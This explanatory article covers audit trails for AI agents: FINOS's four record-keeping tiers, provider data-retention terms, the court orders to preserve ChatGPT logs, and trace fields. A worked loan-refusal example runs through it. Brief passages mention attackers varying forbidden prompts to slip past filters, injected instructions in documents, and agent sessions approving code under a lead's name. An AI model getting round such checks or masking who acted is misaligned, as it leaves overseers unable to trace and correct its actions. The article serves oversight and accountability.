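# Audit records for AI agent decisions, from zero retention to tamper-evident trails

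## What is a decision audit for an AI agent, and what are the four tiers?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that pursues a task by taking actions in other systems. A decision audit is a review of what an agent did in a particular case and whether it should have. The auditor depends almost entirely on what the organisation chose to keep at the time. A decision record is an account of one agent decision, kept for use as evidence.

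Detailed records cost money, can slow the agent down and accumulate personal data, but an organisation that keeps too little may be unable to answer a complaint. The best-known attempt to put the options in order comes from the Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), a nonprofit that promotes open-source software in financial services. Its *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, number MI-21 in the foundation's catalogue of safeguards, describes four tiers, from Tier 0, with almost no record, to Tier 3, with a nearly complete record that is protected against alteration.

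### How an agent reaches a decision

A language model takes in text and produces text. To act on anything, it needs a harness, the software that assembles its input, runs the actions specified in its output and returns the results. Each action is a tool call, which consists of a named tool, such as "send e-mail", and its arguments, such as the address and the message. The model's context is all the input it had when it made a decision, which typically includes the organisation's instructions, the user's request, any documents and the results of earlier tool calls. Model calls and tool calls alternate until the task is finished, and the linked sequence from one run is called a trace. Many organisations use a model operated by another company, the model provider.

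Suppose a lender uses an agent to handle personal loan applications. An applicant fills in a form, and the harness adds it to the model's context alongside the lending policy. The model requests the applicant's credit file, which the harness fetches from a credit bureau. The model summarises the file and calls a scoring tool. The score falls in a middle band, where the policy leaves the outcome to judgement. The model then calls a tool that enters a refusal in the loan system, and the applicant gets a letter. A week later she complains and asks why she was refused.

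Lenders often struggle to explain how a decision was made. FINOS's *Governance as Code*, which includes a demonstration of a loan approval agent, lists the lack of a reconstructable audit trail as a common pitfall. Without such a trail, firms can often say only that "the model decided".

### What ordinary logs leave out

Most software already writes logs. For this loan, the lender's systems would probably log each request's time, the service that made it and whether it succeeded. The log would show every request as successful, because the credit bureau and the scoring tool replied and the loan system accepted the refusal.

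The refusal might have rested on a mistake, though. FINOS (2026) gives a hypothetical case in its AI Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks and safeguards that includes the four tiers. A loan-processing system summarises an application and reports an earlier bankruptcy that the model made up, and the applicant unfairly loses the loan. In an ordinary log, this run would look the same as a sound one, because the log records requests and status codes but not the text passed between the model and the harness, which contains the error.

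With a conventional program, an engineer could run the same application through the same code and watch the error recur. This works poorly for language models because they choose their words partly at random, so identical input can lead to different output. A provider may also change the model without telling its customers. FINOS warns that reproducing a model's earlier behaviour is often impossible unless the operator removes the randomness and tightly controls the inputs. The lender may therefore never be able to recover information it didn't store at the time.

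Authority is also harder to trace. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, points out that existing access controls judge one request at a time and assume a single identity behind it. An agent often acts at the end of a chain. For example, a lending manager delegates to one agent, which delegates to another, which calls a tool. The controls typically keep only the most recent caller. They can also miss a series of steps that are each permitted but together amount to something nobody approved, such as reading confidential material and later sending a message outside the company. If a log records only that a service account entered a refusal, an auditor can't tell from it who gave that account the power to refuse anyone. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops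 internet standards, addresses the same concern. It aims to give auditors a record from which they can rebuild the whole chain from the user's intent to the executed action, including delegations that change along the way.

The complaint about the loan therefore breaks down into five questions:

- What happened? Which tools did the agent call, in what order, and with what results?
- What did the agent know? What was in its context when it refused, and was that information correct?
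- Why did it refuse, when the score left the matter open?
- On whose authority did it act, and did that authority extend to refusals?
- Can anyone outside the lender trust the record?

Even good record-keeping, in the usual sense, does not establish that the records can be trusted. Futurium's *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a European Commission community platform, argues that almost all agent logging shows only that the operator kept a log. An outsider still has to take the operator's word for the contents. Another IETF draft says that operators can change the logs they control.

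### Logging and audit

Tallam distinguishes logging from audit by purpose, although engineers tend to use the terms interchangeably and many firms treat an audit trail as an ordinary log with a compliance label. Logging records events for a developer who is trying to fix a fault. Logs are loosely structured, depend on what each programmer thought worth writing down, and are not guaranteed to be complete or unaltered. An audit produces evidence for an auditor, a regulator or an incident investigator, who may arrive long afterwards and see only part of the system.

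Tallam draws four requirements from this. Audit records must follow one fixed schema so that an auditor can search and compare them. They must be complete by construction, meaning that the system automatically produces one record for every decision. They must be tamper-evident, so that later alterations can be detected. And they must remain useful when some are missing. If the lender can produce its own records but not those of an outside scoring service, the auditor should still be able to narrow down what the agent could have done. This requires the records to distinguish a missing entry from a step at which nothing happened.

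This last requirement is the most demanding, and Tallam tested it with a small implementation on a thousand synthetic workflows. The reconstruction from partial records never left out an action that had taken place. This result supports the internal logic of the design, but the full system has not yet been tested on a live agent benchmark.

Each of Tallam's records holds the full chain of delegation, the decision on whether the action could proceed, the policy clauses behind that decision, a report on whether each part of the system carried it out, identifiers that link the record to related ones, and a cryptographic seal. For the declined loan, such a record would show who acted, under what authority, on which data, under which rules and with what outcome.

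It would not show why the agent refused the applicant. The architecture governs actions, not the model's behaviour, so the record shows why the system *allowed* the agent to enter a refusal: the agent had permission to do so, and no rule prevented it. The applicant wants to know why the agent judged her a poor risk, which the FINOS tiers address directly.

### The four tiers

FINOS ties each tier to the stakes of the use case, and one organisation may well run different agents at different tiers.

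At Tier 0, zero data retention, the organisation does not keep prompts, outputs or reasoning. It does keep basic security events, such as log-ins and denied access attempts, and a document explaining why it keeps so little. Human review of the agent's work replaces a detailed trail, and the priority is to prevent data leaks. FINOS recommends this tier for low-stakes applications under human oversight, for software development where colleagues review the code, and for cases where the risk of a leak outweighs the value of an audit. At Tier 0, the lender could establish that its agent had logged in that morning and that no system had denied it access. The loan system would still record the loan refusal, but nothing would show how the agent reached that decision.

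At Tier 1, basic flow reconstruction, the organisation records the flow of data and prompts, the sources of the input, the times, the tool calls and the final outcome. This lets engineers reproduce a problem in a test environment and find its cause. FINOS says this tier covers what happened but not why, and recommends it for moderate stakes, for development and testing, and for applications that have some other form of oversight. Tier 1 records would already help the applicant a good deal. If the made-up bankruptcy was in the summary that the harness fed back to the model, it would appear in the stored prompts, and an investigator could check the credit file and find no bankruptcy there. The investigator would still have to guess whether the bankruptcy changed the decision. The check also requires the lender to have kept the contents of the credit file, not just a note that the agent fetched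 it.

Tier 2, explicit reasoning generation, adds a written reason that the agent produces before each tool call. Because the reason is written before the action, it cannot have been made up after a complaint. FINOS also asks for explanations in plain language and, where feasible, a confidence score and an account of the alternatives. Its more detailed guidance covers why the agent chose one tool over another and why it passed particular values to it. FINOS recommends this tier for production systems with significant business impact, regulated activities that require an explanation, and customer-facing decisions. A consumer loan fits all three descriptions. Just before the refusal, the record might now contain a sentence citing the middling score and the earlier bankruptcy, which would show a reviewer which claim to check. It is difficult to determine how far such stated reasoning reflects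 what actually produced the decision.

Tier 3, the comprehensive audit trail, keeps all of this and adds the circumstances of the decision. FINOS divides them into customer context (such as the state of the applicant's accounts), business context (the lending policy in force), risk context (risk factors and assessments) and temporal context (timing and market conditions). Tier 3 also includes fuller documentation of the reasoning, integration with regulatory requirements, and cryptographic protection that makes the log tamper-evident. An auditor or public authority should be able to verify the records without privileged access to the operator's systems.

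Live monitoring is the other large addition and, unlike the rest, it works across many decisions. A single refusal may look reasonable, but a sudden rise in refusals or a gap between groups of customers shows up only when someone compares hundreds of decisions. FINOS recommends Tier 3 for high-risk financial transactions, regulatory compliance, safety-critical applications and fully autonomous systems. If no person at the lender reviews refusals before they go out, the loan agent arguably belongs in Tier 3 as well as Tier 2.

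The table lists the five questions about the declined loan alongside what each tier requires. An organisation can store more than its tier's minimum.

| Question | Tier 0 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Only log-ins and refused access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What did the agent know? | No | Largely, from prompts and input sources | Largely, as in Tier 1 | Yes, with customer and business context |
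| Why did it refuse? | No | No | The agent's stated reason | The stated reason, in more detail |
| On whose authority? | No | No | In part: any human approval | In part: human approvals and the rules in force |
| Can an outsider trust the record? | No | No | No | Yes, if the outsider can verify it independently |

The tiers are weakest on authority. FINOS calls for a record of when a person approved or influenced a decision, and of how one agent's decisions affect another's, but no tier specifically requires the full chain of delegation that Tallam puts in every record. A lender could meet every control listed for Tier 3 and still struggle to show who had authorized the agent to refuse loans.

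### Two conditions

At every tier, FINOS's minimum requirement is that the organisation write an architecture decision record (ADR) for each use case. An ADR is a short dated document that states a design choice, the risks weighed and the reasons. Here it should name the tier that applies and contain the risk analysis behind that choice. It should also explicitly compare costs and benefits, since written reasoning adds to the text a model must generate and so raises the cost. The lender would need one ADR for its loan agent and another for an agent that helps its programmers, for example. The ADR matters most at Tier 0, where it may be the only evidence that the organisation deliberately chose not to keep records.

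The other condition is a limit that spending more cannot remove. Some models produce hidden reasoning, which they generate before answering but which the provider withholds or only summarises. The FINOS text gives the example of OpenAI's o1, now an old model. An organisation that calls such a model over the provider's interface cannot capture its complete reasoning. FINOS concludes that such an organisation "cannot achieve full Tier 3 compliance" and should record the gap in its ADR. Tier 2 is less affected, because the lender can still instruct the model to write out a reason before it enters a refusal, and can store that reason, though it may be incomplete.

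FINOS has since become more reserved about recorded reasoning. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* is a 2026 reply to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The reply asks the board to replace "chain-of-thought logging" in its recommendations with the traceability of decisions and actions, because stated reasoning may not match what the model actually did. It cites MI-21 in support, which is a little awkward because written reasoning is what separates Tier 2 from Tier 1.

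### Where the scheme comes from

FINOS is part of the Linux Foundation, and its members include banks, financial technology firms and consultancies. It released a first draft of the AI Governance Framework in October 2024 (FINOS, 2024). Version 1 followed in June 2025 with 34 risks and safeguards, according to *AI Governance Framework v1 Released* (Eberhardt, 2025). Until then the framework had dealt mainly with systems that look up documents and answer questions.

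FINOS extended its framework to agents in autumn 2025. Tetrate (2025), a company that sells networking and AI infrastructure software, announced in October that it had contributed a reference architecture for agents and six new pairs of risks and safeguards. FINOS (2025) presented the same six pairs in November as the core of version 2.0, and credited them jointly to members and contributors from across the industry. Tetrate had a commercial interest in the outcome, since its announcement also promotes a product that enforces the new safeguards. The announcement does not mention the audit tiers, so it is unclear how much Tetrate contributed to them.

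The current version, version 3, dates from 26 October 2026. It keeps the four tiers, and the introduction to the tiers and the text of Tier 0 are the same as in mid-October 2025.

All of this is voluntary industry guidance. FINOS relates the tiers to particular laws and considers that Tier 3 satisfies the EU AI Act's basic requirement for automatic record-keeping, but its interpretation does not bind regulators. A-Team Insight, a trade publication on financial technology, reports that no single standard or architecture yet gives firms end-to-end assurance. A sister FINOS project on cloud controls maps its own draft safeguard, also called *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, to the framework's entry, but the draft has no tiers. It requires a trace of every agent action, including the tools, inputs and rationale, so a programming agent that correctly followed Tier 0 would not comply with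 it.

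## When is it reasonable to keep almost no record?

FINOS justifies Tier 0 partly by the danger of leaks and partly by human review of the agent's work. The strength of each argument depends on the setting and on which of the two meanings of "zero data retention" applies.

### The provider's promise and the organisation's choice

"Zero data retention" is a contract term under which a model provider agrees not to store the prompts an organisation sends or the outputs it receives. The term does not limit what the organisation itself stores. A lender with such a contract could keep every prompt on its own servers for ten years and run its loan agent at Tier 3.

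A lender could delete all its own records, which would put it at Tier 0, while its provider still held the past month's loan applications. An organisation that chooses Tier 0 because it fears leaks therefore has to settle both what it keeps and what its provider keeps.

### What providers keep

By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may include prompts and responses. Its Responses API also stores each response for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off. Zero retention removes both copies, but OpenAI must approve each customer for it. An approved customer can apply the setting to the whole organisation or to a single project.

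Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a similar arrangement. Anthropic stores no customer data after returning the response, except to comply with the law or combat misuse. This policy covers direct calls to its Claude models. It also covers Claude Code, its programming agent, when an organisation uses commercial keys or an enterprise plan, although Anthropic must enable this separately for qualified accounts. It does not cover the consumer apps or the console where developers try out prompts.

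Agents are a poor fit for these terms because many of the features that make them convenient to build rely on stored data. The table shows how long each provider keeps content for customers with zero retention.

| What the customer uses | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Direct model calls | No storage, with small exceptions | No storage, with small exceptions |
| Agents that the provider hosts | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them |
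| Batches of queued requests | Until the customer deletes them | 29 days |
| Uploaded files | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them |
| Code run on the provider's machines | Until the temporary workspace expires | Up to 30 days |
| Content flagged as misuse | Suspected child abuse images, for manual review | Up to two years |

An organisation can get close to zero retention if it writes its own harness and calls the model directly, but not if it uses a hosted agent. If the loan agent uses an outside tool that sends an applicant's details to another company's server, that company's retention policy applies to those details.

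Even direct calls leave a small amount of data behind. OpenAI may hold an encrypted, processed form of recent prompts for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated requests. Anthropic keeps the results of the safety classifiers that check traffic for misuse, but not the text they checked.

### How an agent remembers when the provider stores nothing

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next. If the provider doesn't store the conversation, the harness has to resend it with every call. For the loan agent, the second call would contain the lending policy, the application, the model's request for the credit file and the file. The third would contain all of that plus the score.

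Long runs eventually exceed the model's context window, so providers offer compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a shorter version. Anthropic returns the result to the customer, whose harness sends it back with the next call, so Anthropic does not need to keep a copy. OpenAI likewise retains nothing from compaction when the customer has turned storage off.

Hidden reasoning can be passed between calls the same way. The provider encrypts the reasoning and returns it with the answer as a block of unreadable text. The harness includes the block in its next call, and the provider decrypts it, lets the model continue from it and then discards it. A lender that saved these blocks would have a record that only its provider could read.

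### The 2026 change for the strongest models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention as a standard option for its most capable models. It now keeps prompts and outputs from these models for at least 30 days, even when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's *Covered Models* first listed Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and has included Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 since 9 November. Customers with zero retention can still use it with earlier models.

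Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company stores conversations because some attacks can't be detected from any single request. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through, and a system that deletes each request as soon as it has answered cannot detect the pattern. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. Approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and the system records each access in a log that they cannot alter.

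Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found these models difficult to use on these terms. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise the company worked out with more than a hundred of them, including large US banks. The monitoring continues, but customers can keep the data in their own cloud accounts, and their own staff receive the alerts. Until this arrangement is ready, eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero retention for internal business applications.

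OpenAI, by contrast, kept zero retention for its frontier models and previewed a system that looks for misuse across related requests, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its staff would see only the category and severity of an alert. But OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

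Both designs look for patterns over time, so someone has to keep the prompts, and both companies now offer to leave them with the customer. OpenAI requires customers that combine zero retention with the new monitoring to set up their own storage. An organisation that had chosen Tier 0 would then hold material it had decided not to keep. As these schemes spread, organisations using the strongest models may find it hard to have zero retention both at the provider and in their own systems.

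### What nobody stored, nobody can demand

If an organisation never keeps prompts, it cannot leak them and intruders cannot steal them. Data-protection law also favours collecting less. Court orders are a less obvious risk of keeping records, and a copyright case against OpenAI has shown how large that risk can be.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to train language models, and other publishers joined. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their work. In January 2025 they complained that OpenAI was deleting some of those logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first declined to order OpenAI to preserve all of them. She asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete, and OpenAI cited privacy laws around the world and its users' wishes.

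By May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang had no assurance that OpenAI would preserve anything without an order. Her order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) directed the company to keep all "output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. She refused OpenAI's request to reconsider. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order on 26 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

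The order affected many people and businesses outside the lawsuit. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and businesses that called OpenAI's models without a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI separately stored chats that users had deleted and that it would normally have erased within 30 days. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or the version for universities. It also did not affect zero-retention customers, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. This is OpenAI's own account, but it fits the order's wording, which covered data that the company would otherwise have deleted and did not require it to record anything new.

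A 30-day deletion schedule gives much weaker protection than it appears to, because a court can suspend it in a lawsuit between other parties. A business that relied on the schedule had its prompts kept for months because a newspaper was suing its supplier.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025. In October, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved the agreement that ended it, in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving the logs of accounts linked to web domains that the publishers had named.

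By then the dispute had moved from keeping logs to handing them over. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations, drawn at random from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI proposed to search for the relevant ones instead, but lost. Stein affirmed Wang's orders in January 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. According to the National Law Review, Wang had considered users' privacy and found three safeguards sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting how the parties could use the material. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample left out business and API customers. An ordinary API customer's data could therefore have been preserved under the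 May order but excluded from this sample.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, of 78 million and 10 million, again with identifying details removed. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) published the wording of the order. In July the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had deleted conversation logs and concealed tools that could search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. The publishers have largely won the dispute over access to the logs so far, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported in early November that the parties were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could settle the main issues without a trial.

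For a lender, the case supports zero retention at the provider more clearly than Tier 0. An applicant who sued over a refusal would demand records from the lender, and a contract with the model provider would not protect the lender's own copies. In its *Special Edition* (2025), the law firm Anderson Kill calls the ruling particularly relevant to organisations that use AI tools internally, because courts are starting to decide when those organisations must produce AI-generated records.

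Timing also matters, because a firm that has never stored prompts is in a very different position from one that starts deleting them when it expects a dispute. The October agreement expressly preserved the parties' duties under the federal rule on lost electronic evidence, and the July motion shows that deletion can itself be the basis for an accusation.

Having no record can also hurt the organisation that chose not to keep one. Wang reasoned in part that the logs might be relevant to OpenAI's own fair use defence. A lender accused of discrimination might want to show what information its agent had, but could not do so at Tier 0.

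### Can code review stand in for a record?

Software development is the best case for Tier 0 because the work already produces a record. A programming agent typically submits its changes as a pull request, a proposal to alter the shared code. A reviewer reads the altered lines, comments, and approves or rejects them. The team merges approved changes into the main code, and the version history keeps every altered line with the time and the submitting account. The team can usually reverse a bad change.

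The history does not contain the prompts, the files the agent read or the commands it ran. Suppose the lender's programming agent opens a file of customer data while looking for a fault, copies part of it to an outside service and then writes a good fix. The code reviewer sees only the fix, but security investigators often need to know what the agent did along the way. Tier 0's basic security log would help only if some system had refused the agent access.

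Even as a check on the product, review is less reliable than an approval mark suggests. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to approve each change. The company recorded 360 such approvals. Of these, 259 came from the engineers' accounts, at a median of 6.5 per reviewer per active day. The other 101 came from the lead's account, and 88 of those were for the engineers' changes. Agent sessions submitted all 88 under the lead's name.

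Someone may still have been paying attention. One engineer described a routine in which review agents read the change, run the tests and draft the comments, and the engineer then reads the findings and decides whether to post them. That routine caught a test that had passed in the official run "by luck" and failed three times out of five on the engineer's own machine. Reviewers asked for changes on 5.2% of pull requests under the rule, up from 2.7% before it, but neither figure shows how closely anyone read the code. An investigator would need the agent session records to find out whether a person or an agent did the reviewing, and Tier 0 discards those records.

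The amount of human attention also varies by agent. In *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), among pull requests with review records, GitHub Copilot's received an average of 3.6 human reviews, while Devin's and Codex's typically received one or two quick ones. The comparison is rough because only about half of Copilot's pull requests and 5.4% of Codex's had such records.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 4.5% of merged changes from agents needed a verified fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for changes written by people. That rate is low enough to tolerate for most software. The bigger problem for Tier 0 is that, at the time of merging, the changes that later needed fixing looked almost the same as the others in data such as size and review activity. An auditor therefore can't identify the bad approvals from the approval records and has to read the code. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026)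 similarly found that quick merging and high acceptance of agent-written repairs did not reliably go with better code.

AI reviewers can narrow the gap. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, a benchmark from October 2026, tests them on old pull requests containing bugs that people later confirmed. The best reviewer, running Claude Opus 5, scored 79.6% on bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% on those found only afterwards. The second group had passed the projects' existing checks, so a reviewer that finds nearly two-thirds of them is a useful addition to those checks. It did worse on large, mixed changes and on bugs that require an understanding of distant parts of the program. The scores also don't measure how many bugs human reviewers miss, because the test excludes bugs that nobody ever found.

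*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and proposes replacing human approval with an automated sign-off made up of test results, security scans and reasoning traces. FINOS allows Tier 0 because a person checks the work, so that reason would no longer apply. The proposal would also replace the person's check with more records, including the written reasoning that belongs to Tier 2.

Tier 0 is easiest to defend for a programming agent that works in an isolated copy of the code, has no access to customer data or live systems, and hands its changes to someone who actually reads them. Almost everything it can change is then recorded in the version history. The argument weakens with each password or live connection the agent receives, because more of what it does will not show up in the code.

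### The declined loan at Tier 0

A refused loan has no equivalent of the version history. Suppose a lender ran its loan agent at Tier 0 and had an employee approve each refusal, as the tier requires. If an applicant complains a week later, an investigator will find her application form, the refusal, a copy of the letter, the employee's approval and a security log showing nothing unusual. The credit bureau and the scoring service may also have records of the agent's requests, which would confirm that it obtained her file and a score.

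None of this shows what the model wrote about her. If its summary contained the made-up bankruptcy and the employee read only the summary, the human check did not catch the error. After a week of approving refusals, the employee probably does not remember the case.

The provider might still have a copy, depending on settings that the lender may have chosen for unrelated reasons. After a week, the response would still exist under OpenAI's default storage but not under zero retention.

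The lender can still correct her case. An employee can fetch a fresh credit file, see that it contains no bankruptcy, and decide the application again. But the lender cannot tell her why it refused her the first time. It would also have no reason to suspect that the model had invented a bankruptcy, and no way to search its past refusals for other applicants affected by the same error.

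## What must be logged to reconstruct what an agent did?

With Tier 1 records, the lender could find out where the invented bankruptcy came from. FINOS lists the kinds of information to keep but prescribes no format, so each organisation has to choose its own fields.

### A trace of the declined loan

Recording starts when the application arrives. The harness gives the run an identifier and records what triggered it, which agent is handling it and on whose behalf. The harness stores the full input before each model call and the reply after it. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness records the arguments, runs the tool and records the result. Each entry includes its step number and the number of the step that led to it, which keeps the order clear when an agent makes several calls at once.

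If a harness logs a call's arguments first and then crashes while recording a refusal, the unfinished entry still shows that the agent attempted the call. A harness that writes a single entry after each call would leave no record of the attempt.

For the declined loan, a short trace might look like this:

| Step | Time | Event | Stored content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11 | Model call | Input: instructions, lending policy, application. Output: request for the credit file |
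| 2 | 10:02:14 | Tool call to the credit bureau | Arguments: applicant 8841. Result: the full file, with two late payments and no bankruptcy |
| 3 | 10:02:17 | Model call | Input: everything so far. Output: a summary listing two late payments and a bankruptcy, and a request for a score |
| 4 | 10:02:22 | Tool call to the scoring tool | Arguments: income, debts, two late payments, one bankruptcy. Result: 612, in the middle band |
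| 5 | 10:02:23 | Model call | Input: everything so far. Output: request to enter a refusal |
| 6 | 10:02:26 | Tool call to the loan system | Arguments: refuse application 4417. Result: accepted, letter queued |

The bankruptcy is missing from the bureau's file in step 2 and first appears in the model's output in step 3, so the bureau is not at fault. In step 4, the model passed the bankruptcy to the scoring tool, so the score is wrong too.

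The scoring tool is a conventional program, so the lender can run it again without the bankruptcy. If the corrected score is above the middle band, the policy would have required an approval, and the lender knows that the error caused the applicant's refusal without needing to know the model's reasons. If the corrected score stays in the middle band, the lender can't tell from the trace whether the model would still have refused her.

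The lender can also search its other stored runs for summaries that mention a bankruptcy when the credit file has none.

### The fields of a usable record

The trace above leaves out details that an auditor would want. A full entry for step 6 might contain the following:

| Field | Entry for the refusal |
|---|---|
| Run and step | Run 4417, step 6, following step 5 |
| Agent | Loan agent, version 3.2 |
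| User | Applicant 8841, through the web form |
| Delegated authority | From the head of consumer lending: may approve or refuse loans up to €15,000 |
| Model | The name the harness requested and the name the provider returned |
| Instructions | Prompt version 27, lending policy of 1 March |
| Context | Pointer to the stored input of step 5 |
| Tool and arguments | Enter decision: refuse application 4417 |
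| Policy decision | Allowed, because the loan is within the agent's limit |
| Human input | None |
| Outcome | Loan system accepted the refusal, letter queued |
| Time | Start and end of the call |

FINOS intends its more detailed list of fields mainly for Tiers 2 and 3. Two of those fields are easy enough to record at Tier 1 as well: what triggered the run, and when a person gave input or approval.

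Ordinary logs lack the authority field more often than any other. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats the tool call as the basic unit for checking and recording, because that is where a model's plan becomes an action with outside effects. It describes each call by seven elements: the chain of people and agents behind it, the operation, its target, the arguments, the scope of the delegated authority, the time and session, and evidence of where the content came from. Its review found few documented deployments that reliably let a person trace each consequential action to whoever authorised it, confirm that it stayed within bounds, and contest it afterwards.

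They also separate the history of authority from the history of information. In the loan example, authority passes from the head of lending to the agent, while information passes from the credit bureau to the model's summary. The distinction matters when the agent reads a document or e-mail containing text that works as an instruction. The record of authority would look normal, and an investigator could find the cause only from a record of where each part of the context came from.

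A version number for the prompt or the lending policy is useful only if the lender also keeps the text of every version. The log also needs the full context of each model call, because the harness may trim or compact earlier messages between calls. Each call repeats most of the previous one, but if the lender stores only the new messages, combining them may not reproduce what the model received.

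In September 2026 Anthropic examined a run of nearly 1,900 actions in which compaction had occurred twice. It paused the stored run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Almost none of the answers just before the second compaction acknowledged that they might, compared with about 40% just after it. An investigator with only the original messages could not explain the jump.

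### Where to capture the record

A tool call passes through several layers of software, and an organisation can record it at any of them.

| Place | What it can capture | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own code | Business details, such as which lending rule a function applied | Anything the programmer did not think to record |
| The harness | The full context, the model's replies, and each tool call with its result | What a tool does internally, and actions that bypass the harness |
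| A gateway in front of the tools | The caller, the arguments, the result, and whether the call was allowed | The model's context, and any text that never becomes part of a tool call |
| The operating system | Programs started, files opened, network connections made | The purpose of an action, and the content of encrypted traffic |

The harness is the best single place for Tier 1 logging, since it assembles the context and so has all of it. But it may not record what happens inside a tool call. If a programming agent calls a tool that runs a script, and the script opens a hundred files, the harness would record only one call. An organisation that uses a provider-hosted agent doesn't control the harness and gets only the records the provider makes available.

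A gateway is a server that every tool call has to pass through. Many organisations connect their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that makes a common gateway easier to build. A study cited by Surapani and colleagues counted 177,436 such tools in public repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026. A gateway can also block calls, so it is a natural place to record the policy decision. The gateway runs separately from the agent's software, so a fault in the harness need not affect it.

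In the loan example, the gateway's records would reveal the mistake, but only because the model passed the bankruptcy to the scoring tool as an argument. If the model had mentioned the bankruptcy only in its summary, the gateway would have recorded a correct credit file, a correct score and a refusal.

Recording in the operating system suits programming agents best, since much of their work happens inside scripts. It would add little for the loan agent, because the operating system could record a connection to the credit bureau at 10:02:14 but not which applicant the request concerned. The lender also cannot install such a recorder on its provider's machines.

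The lender could sensibly log tool calls in both the harness and the gateway, giving each call an identifier that appears in both logs. A gateway entry with no matching harness entry would then point to an action the harness failed to record.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Organisations can use existing field names from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the data programs produce about their own operation. Many monitoring products already accept its format. The format's basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end, and linked spans make up a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the fields for model calls and tool calls.

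Every span for a model call must name the operation and the provider. Other fields cover the conversation, the settings, the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) the model read and wrote, and the reason it stopped. The model requested and the model that answered have separate fields, since a harness might ask for "gpt-4" and get a reply from "gpt-4-0613". The provider name is less reliable. Several companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, so recording software may attribute a call to OpenAI when another company's model answered it.

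By default, none of the content is captured. OpenTelemetry treats the instructions, input messages, model output, and tool call arguments and results as optional, and it tells makers of recording software to leave out prompts and outputs unless the user turns them on. The reasons are sensible, since this text is often long and sensitive, and the people who need operational data should not necessarily be able to read it.

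A lender that wants Tier 1 records, however, could install a compliant product, see complete-looking traces on its dashboard, and discover after a complaint that the product, on its default settings, had not recorded the credit file or the summary. The trace of the declined loan would contain all six steps and their times but not the invented bankruptcy.

OpenTelemetry describes recording the content directly on the spans as suitable for test systems, or for cases where the volume is manageable and the storage complies with privacy rules. For production, it recommends keeping the content in a separate store with its own access controls and recording only a reference on the span. The April 2026 text still listed a common format for those references as future work, so two products may link to stored content in different ways.

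Ordinary monitoring practices can also damage an audit record. Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of traces, which is enough to measure speed but may omit the trace needed to answer an applicant's complaint. They may also cut off long messages. OpenTelemetry's guidance permits truncation, but it recommends that any function for saving content to a separate store run even for traces outside the sample.

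The conventions are unfinished, so field names may change. OpenTelemetry (2026) set up a separate repository for them in May. According to the AI infrastructure vendor TrueFoundry, they still had "Development" status and no official release on 21 August. Automatic recording may also miss tool calls, because an organisation's own code often runs the tools directly. OpenTelemetry asks developers to add the missing spans by hand.

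A more basic gap, which TinyFish points out in a commentary on the conventions, is that their fields identify the agent that ran and its version but not who authorised it or under what limits. OpenTelemetry designed the fields for developers. A lender can add its own fields for delegated authority and policy decisions, but other organisations' software won't automatically recognise them.

### Reading, replaying and re-running

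People use "reconstruction" for three different activities, which need different records and support different conclusions.

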